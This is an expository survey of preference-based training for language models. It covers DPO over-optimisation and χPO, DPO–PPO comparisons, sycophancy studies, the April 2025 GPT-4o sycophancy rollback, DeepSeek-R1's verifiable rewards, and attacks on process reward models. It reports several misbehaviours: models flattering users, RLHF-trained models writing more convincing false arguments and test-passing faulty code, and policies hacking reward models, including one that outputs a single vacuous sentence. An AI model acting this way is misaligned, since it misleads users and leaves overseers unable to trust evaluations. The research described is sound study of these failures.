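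Likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers lose probability, is not enough to show that training has gone wrong. The reference policy had usually trained on preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. Averaged over the reference's own samples, Δ is minus a KL divergence and cannot be positive, so preferred answers will typically lose some probability whenever the policy changes. In these experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as preferred answers lost probability, and became worse only later.

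The metrics that training already produces were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the preferred answer of a pair above the rejected one, had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more useful. A separate reward model at least scores the answers that the policy currently writes, even if it overrates them. DPO training doesn't score new answers, so the developer has to sample and evaluate some separately to notice over-optimisation.

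### Length under DPO

Park and colleagues had already shown that DPO makes answers steadily longer, and that beyond some point the extra length no longer improves the win rate. The comparisons favour longer answers somewhat, and training amplifies this preference. Park and colleagues added a correction for length to the loss. When Rafailov and colleagues tested the correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it changed how quality varied with KL divergence, but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The corrected model also did worse than the ordinary one when both stayed close to the reference policy, although it did better once the researchers took length into account.

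Rafailov and colleagues then fitted a linear regression of implicit reward on length, using each policy's own answers. Length explained much more of the variation for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more when the KL constraint was tight. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its reference model, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred answers. If so, raising β to curb over-optimisation makes the policy change less, but a larger share of that change may be in length alone.

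### A stronger penalty

DPO can over-optimise without a separate reward model because its loss does not rule out bad policies. Xu and colleagues proved that any policy that reinforcement learning can reach by exploiting a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, and the three-answer example shows that DPO allows other bad policies as well. Rafailov and colleagues add that a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers, which can leave infinitely many policies with the same lowest loss. For instance, if one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor, even if nearly all the probability has moved to an answer nobody has rated.

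Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that part of the fault lies with the KL divergence, which is too weak a penalty. They replace it with a mixture of the KL and chi-squared divergences. The chi-squared divergence is

½ · (E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] − 1)

The average in this formula also appears, under a square root, in the limit on how wrong a reward model can be when a policy moves away from the reference. Penalising this average therefore discourages the policy from moving to where the learned reward could be badly wrong, which is a form of pessimism.

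The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), with z + log z, and it also limits how large the margin can get. The same implicit reward then corresponds to a much smaller change in the model's behaviour. For example, with β = 0.1 and ignoring the constant for each prompt, an implicit reward of 1 means log z = 10 under DPO, which makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. Under χPO it means z + log z = 10, which makes the answer about 8 times as likely.

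An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows why that matters. The reference policy writes a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes one excellent answer (worth 1) and one terrible answer (worth 0) 5% of the time each, and otherwise writes worthless ones. The developer knows that one of the two rare answers is excellent, but neither appears in the data, and the fitted reward confuses them. With β = 0.1, these are the best policies under the wrong reward:

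| Policy | Decent answer | Terrible answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO puts nearly all its probability on an answer it has no data about, and ends up performing far worse than the reference policy it started from. χPO has the same error in its reward estimate, but still improves on the reference policy because it keeps some probability on the decent answer.

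Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With n comparisons, χPO's shortfall relative to any other policy shrinks as √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover that policy. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy it might have produced. The proof assumes that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that differences in implicit reward stay within a known limit for all answers. They also showed that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee without Bradley-Terry.

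They also ran a small experiment on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the model's summaries over a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

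At the standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference is within the margin of error. Bad settings do much less harm to χPO, though its win rate also fell after four passes with β = 0.05.

The added z matters only for answers that have become more likely, a limitation that the experiment doesn't show. In the earlier example, where the preferred answer lost 5 nats and the rejected one 25, χPO's unclipped loss is almost identical to DPO's. In the theory, the assumed limit on implicit rewards protects the policy, and this limit also covers answers outside the data. A stronger penalty also can't correct a mistake that raters made consistently.

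### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

If DPO also over-optimises, a developer has to choose between the two methods by their results. Xu and colleagues compared them on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates new answers, a reward model or a test suite labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The dialogue and safety results in the table come from Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results come from a Code Llama model with 34 billion.

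| Training | Dialogue score | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Introductory problems solved (APPS) | Contest problems solved (CodeContests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The dialogue, safety and helpfulness figures come from separate reward models that were not used in training. These models may share some errors with the reward model that PPO optimised, which would favour PPO. With GPT-4 as a more independent judge, PPO's dialogue answers beat DPO's in 42% of cases, lost in 30% and tied in 28%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

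The most dramatic results came from programming. PPO's reward there came from running test cases, so these results don't show the value of a learned reward model. After DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset, the model produced mostly meaningless snippets and solved no problems. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On APPS, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

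Xu and colleagues tuned PPO extensively. With a small batch size and default methods, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the supervised model. Rescaling the reward signal within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%. A developer who tried PPO without these adjustments could reasonably have concluded that iterative DPO was better.

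DPO was sensitive to its training data. When Xu and colleagues applied it to a model whose earlier training data were unlike the safety comparisons, only 55.4% of the model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers increased it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs with two safe answers increased it to 95.8%, though this last step made the answers much less helpful. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs like these do the most damage.

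In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Larger reward models helped by up to 5% in mathematics, but hardly at all elsewhere. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget would gain more from improving the preference data than from switching algorithms.

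Comparisons from 2026 add less new evidence than their dates suggest. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has more potential than DPO, but its table of GPT-4 judgements has the same figures (42, 28 and 30) as Xu and colleagues' table, so the results don't appear to come from a new test.

### Why a separate judge can help

PPO differs from DPO in two ways that these comparisons don't always separate. It trains on the policy's own current answers (on-policy data), and it scores them with a separate network. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that, at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, methods that used fresh samples produced better answers than methods that used a fixed dataset. Poor coverage or quality in the fixed dataset could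 not fully explain the gap. The policies trained on fixed data were better at identifying which of two answers people preferred but worse at writing good ones. This agrees with the weak relation between implicit-reward accuracy and answer quality that Rafailov and colleagues observed.

A reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no new information about what people want, so it may seem puzzling that a reward model helps at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it helps because judging an answer is often simpler than generating one. A few comparisons may be enough to learn that readers like a summary to mention a story's main event, but writing such a summary requires finding that event in every new story. On this account, the reward model first learns the simple rule, and reinforcement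 learning then searches only for policies that do well by it. DPO needs more data because it has to search directly among all possible policies. If judging is no simpler than writing, the reward model should have no such advantage.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a separate preference model generalises better than the implicit one in a DPO policy. On newly generated answers, the separate model, trained only to predict choices, classified preferences more accurately, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. An iterative method can use such a model to choose the best and worst of several new answers as its next training pair.

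This advantage lasts only while the separate model is accurate on the policy's answers, and over-optimisation can still reverse it.

### How developers used DPO

Meta used both a reward model and DPO to train Llama 3, whose largest model had 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained the reward model on human comparisons and then used it for rejection sampling, in which the current policy generated typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and the reward model picked the best one. Meta added the selected answers to the data for supervised fine-tuning. It then applied DPO, mainly to recent comparisons of answers from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta ran the whole process six times.

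This recipe addressed several of DPO's known weaknesses. Meta collected new comparisons in each round, which kept the data close to the policy's current outputs. To counteract likelihood displacement, Meta added a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards high probability on preferred answers. It also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this made models repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

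Meta had also tried PPO and similar algorithms, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' ranking, but Meta was comparing complete training processes at a much larger scale, and its version of DPO used newer data than most academic tests did.

Llama 3 thus replaced PPO with DPO but kept the learned reward model, using it to select training examples rather than to train the policy directly. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 10 to 30 answers amounts to 1.4 to 2.4 nats of optimisation per round, which is little compared with the amount that produced nonsense in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The reward model's influence could still build up over six rounds, since each selected answer became an example to imitate. Later open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also kept a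 DPO stage and followed it with reinforcement learning.

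## Sycophancy shows that raters can reward the wrong answer (2023–2025)

Whether a developer fits a reward model or uses DPO, the policy learns from people's choices between answers. The learned score may predict those choices badly (a wrong estimate), or predict them well when people chose the worse answer (a wrong target). A developer can distinguish these problems by asking new raters to judge the trained policy's answers and checking the answers against the facts. If approval falls while the score rises, that indicates a wrong estimate, whereas rising approval with unchanged accuracy indicates a wrong target.

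Sycophancy is the best-studied example of a wrong target. A sycophantic assistant may praise a weak argument because the user likes it, or drop a correct answer because the user objects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%. Overall, the assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

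Sycophancy persisted in later models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models of that year affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

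Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main methods and criticised researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### What the comparisons reward

To see whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained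 on the same data.

A single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points, with everything else equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, but truth and agreement conflict when the user is wrong. The analysis used the human choices themselves, so errors in a reward model can't explain the result.

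Sharma and colleagues also tested that conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they compared a persuasive paragraph supporting it with a correction. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above a one-line correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

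The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader could reasonably find a bare denial unhelpful. The comparison with a full explanation is fairer. The researchers also showed those pairs to crowd-workers, five for each misconception, and told them not to look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The test was severe because the researchers had told a model to deceive people subtly, then used a preference model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The crowd-workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no belief of their own to protect. The experiment therefore shows that people can fail to recognise a persuasive falsehood, but it is weaker evidence of how much they enjoy agreement.

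Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on their work. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

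### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

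Suppose agreement raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Suppose also that the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and that the answers differ in no other way that affects reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24/β). With the same rater bias, agreement therefore rises only to 24% when β = 1, but to 74% when β = 0.1.

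In practice, truthfulness also earns reward and can cancel or reverse this gap, which may explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. The effect also depends on the starting policy. If that policy agrees with the false belief once in 1,000 answers, the same gap and β = 0.1 raise the rate to about 1%. But Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score higher on average.

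In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common but did not occur on every prompt. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example, the penalty would be 0.24. To avoid penalising agreement with users who are right, a developer has to know which users are wrong, and the comparisons don't contain that information.

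### Approval rises while accuracy does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs.

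The researchers trained the models with PPO and recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
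|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions the models got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

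The evaluators were as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the trained model's false arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the program from before RLHF, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's own tests.

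All three runs would have counted as improvements under the usual check, in which new raters judge the trained policy. Stiennon and colleagues could detect over-optimisation because raters disliked the resulting summaries, but in this experiment a developer who read a few examples would probably be fooled as the evaluators were. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector based on a model's internal activations. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs did little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

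When the researchers used correctness itself as the reward, accuracy improved and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. It is less clear whether the flaw was in the human judgements or in the reward models' estimates of them. The task-specific reward model had learned from evaluators with no time limit, yet it produced the largest rise in wrong judgements.

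The setup also made errors hard to catch. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues didn't test how the results would change with more time or more expert judges. In the programming run, they imitated human judgement with the two simplest tests for each problem instead of a learned reward model, after noticing that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

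### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

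The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers, which users sometimes favour.

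Adding a useful signal can have this effect even if the original one stays the same. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the user ratings add 2. If the ratings carry 20% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

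By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though it had passed tests of user approval. The trial and the new reward both measured whether users liked the answers, so the trial wasn't an independent check on the reward. This one case can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. If the explanation is right, the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy,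 so the case is stronger evidence against users' quick ratings of their own conversations than against learned rewards in general.

### Removing the reward model keeps the target

DPO learns from the same comparisons, so switching to it would not correct a wrong target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that replacing people with AI judges passes the judges' biases on to the policy.

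In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy before and after each available stage of training. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In some tests the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, and in others the user objected after the model answered.

They also measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer, because a model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs that preference. Post-training made the preference about 2 to 20 times stronger. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than the original model, even though the suggestion influences it just as much.

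Suggestions in the prompt influenced every model, including those with no post-training, and a professor's claim generally influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give in to an objection came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without post-training mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

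This behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage, including DPO. So a policy can become more sycophantic without a separate reward model, though preference training can reduce sycophancy. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of a training recipe was responsible. They also looked only at which letter the model chose, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

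### Better judges and better instructions

The natural response is to improve the human signal rather than abandon it. Sharma and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. Before the Claude 2 preference model scored an answer, they inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to provide it. The answers chosen with this prompt were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen by the same model without it. The preference model could evidently detect more of the falsehoods than its ordinary scores reflected. The result is also some evidence for giving judges written guidelines, an approach later developed further in rubric rewards.

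In another test, the researchers took 4,096 answers per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic and used the preference model to select the best. Without the truthfulness prompt, about 75% of the answers it selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer if one existed. With the prompt, it did somewhat better across all the misconceptions but remained well short of the ideal.

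Asking more raters helps only if most of them would judge correctly. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the true answer, a majority vote chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking a single rater.

Another option is to help raters find errors. Wen and colleagues list several ways to do this, including AI-written critiques, automatically generated test cases and debates between models. They point out that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. In their comparison run, they rewarded correct answers directly instead of relying on raters' judgement, but this is possible only for tasks where a developer can check correctness.

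## Programs that check answers replace reward models in reasoning (2024–2025)

In much of mathematics and programming, developers can use a short program to check whether an answer is correct, instead of scoring it with a network trained on comparisons. Researchers call the program's score a verifiable reward. A policy can't raise this score by sounding confident or agreeing with the user, and the program applies the same rule to unusual answers as to ordinary ones. As long as the check matches the task, this avoids two problems with learned reward models, which can misjudge unfamiliar text and can learn from raters who approved wrong answers.

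### What the programs check

In mathematics the usual check is answer matching. The model is instructed to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, but it doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

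For code, the checking program runs the model's solution on a set of test cases, so the reward is only as reliable as the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek created tests for more than 7,000 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their own tests private. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The researchers discarded tests that gave wrong results on solutions known to be correct, then kept those that exposed solutions known to be faulty. A faulty program can still pass these tests, which later became an important problem.

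Format rules check only layout, for instance whether the model has put its reasoning between two tags and its answer after them. Similar rules can enforce a user's explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

### Tülu 3 names the method

Xu and colleagues had already trained a model on test results with PPO. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, which describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The data they released for RLVR cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and precise instruction following. The table gives scores for the largest model (405 billion parameters) after each stage.

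| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference of a model judge) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

RLVR added only 1 point to the average. Its clearest effect was on MATH, where it added 7.4 points after DPO had lowered the score by 3.5. On AlpacaEval, which scores answers by a judge's preferences, DPO added 19.4 points and RLVR added 1.6. In this recipe, the programmatic check supplemented preference training in the areas it covered, but preference training still produced most of the gain on general answers.

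### Scoring answers against their group

A single 0 or 1 is little information about an answer of several thousand tokens, and PPO uses it awkwardly. PPO's value model has to predict the final reward from a partly written answer, which is hard if the policy may later notice a mistake and start again. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the others:

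advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As in PPO, training then favours the answers that did better than expected, which here means those with a positive advantage.

In a group of 16 answers of which 4 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other groups of 16.

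| Correct answers | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when it is rare. But if all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the model already solves some of the time.

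Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty. When a program supplies the reward, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference policy in memory. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at the default used in most public versions, but nearly matched GRPO after they tuned that setting. GRPO's advantage is thus mainly that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to get working.

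### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The most influential test of verifiable rewards came in January 2025 with two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit which methods the model tried. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so programs scored about 5.3 million answers, too many for human raters to score.

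R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several of its answers reached 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. Growing length had been a sign of over-optimisation with reward models, but R1-Zero's rewards had no term for length.

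The KL penalty barely restrained this training. Its coefficient was 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, which let the model keep moving further from where it began. Gao and colleagues' learned proxies failed under this kind of sustained optimisation. Answer matching did not fail here. Accuracy on the 2024 problems was still high at the end of training, even though the researchers had taken their mathematics training questions only from competitions before 2023.

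Guo and colleagues kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to hack such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the models takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. Both reasons fit the earlier evidence. But they didn't report a matched run in which a learned model scored the same mathematics questions, so their results don't measure how much worse a learned model would have done.

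### DeepSeek-R1 still needed reward models

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one answer. It also did poorly on tasks its rewards didn't cover, such as writing. For R1, the model DeepSeek meant people to use, Guo and colleagues alternated two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning. The first round of reinforcement learning used programmatic rewards, including one for the share of words in the right language. The second combined programmatic rewards with two learned reward models.

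The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well as the summary.

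| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after programmatic rewards | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after programmatic and learned rewards | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Programmatic rewards alone raised mathematics scores substantially but AlpacaEval scores only a little. The largest AlpacaEval gain, 25.5 points, came in the final round, the only one with learned rewards. Other things also changed in that round, and AlpacaEval's judge is itself a language model whose preferences may overlap with DeepSeek-V3's. Even so, the gain is hard to explain without the reward models.

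Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A figure in their supplement illustrates this. As training against the helpfulness model continues, the model's reward trends upward while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines.

This looks like over-optimisation in a leading developer's own training. The answers may not have become less helpful, since Codeforces measures programming and the helpfulness model was trained only on questions that need no lengthy reasoning. The policy may instead have lost an ability that the reward didn't measure. Either way, a developer has much the same problem, because the reward and a casual reading of chat answers could both have looked fine while the model got worse at programming. The researchers noticed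 the decline because they had a separate test with objective answers.

### Rewarding each step

Answer matching doesn't identify which part of a failed solution went wrong. A process reward model is meant to do this by scoring each step of the reasoning. If a ten-step solution has an error in the seventh step, an ideal process reward model would give the first six steps high scores and the seventh a low one, so that training wouldn't discourage the good steps along with the bad one.

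DeepSeek tried using a process reward model and dropped it. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps. They also believed that a process reward model, as a learned reward model, would inevitably lead to reward hacking. They still found it good at choosing the best of several finished answers, which involves much less optimisation against the reward model than large-scale reinforcement learning does.

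In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how well process reward models withstand optimisation. Rewording existing solutions or changing their length hardly affected the scores. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but by only 0.15 for Skywork. Deleting the question lowered the scores by just 0.07 and 0.20 respectively, so neither model's scores depended much on the question.

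Next, they searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One string, made up mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's average changed much less, and the Qwen model was resistant.

That resistance didn't carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within about 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model checks for errors, and a solution's reward is its lowest step score, so text that makes no claims isn't penalised.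 With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

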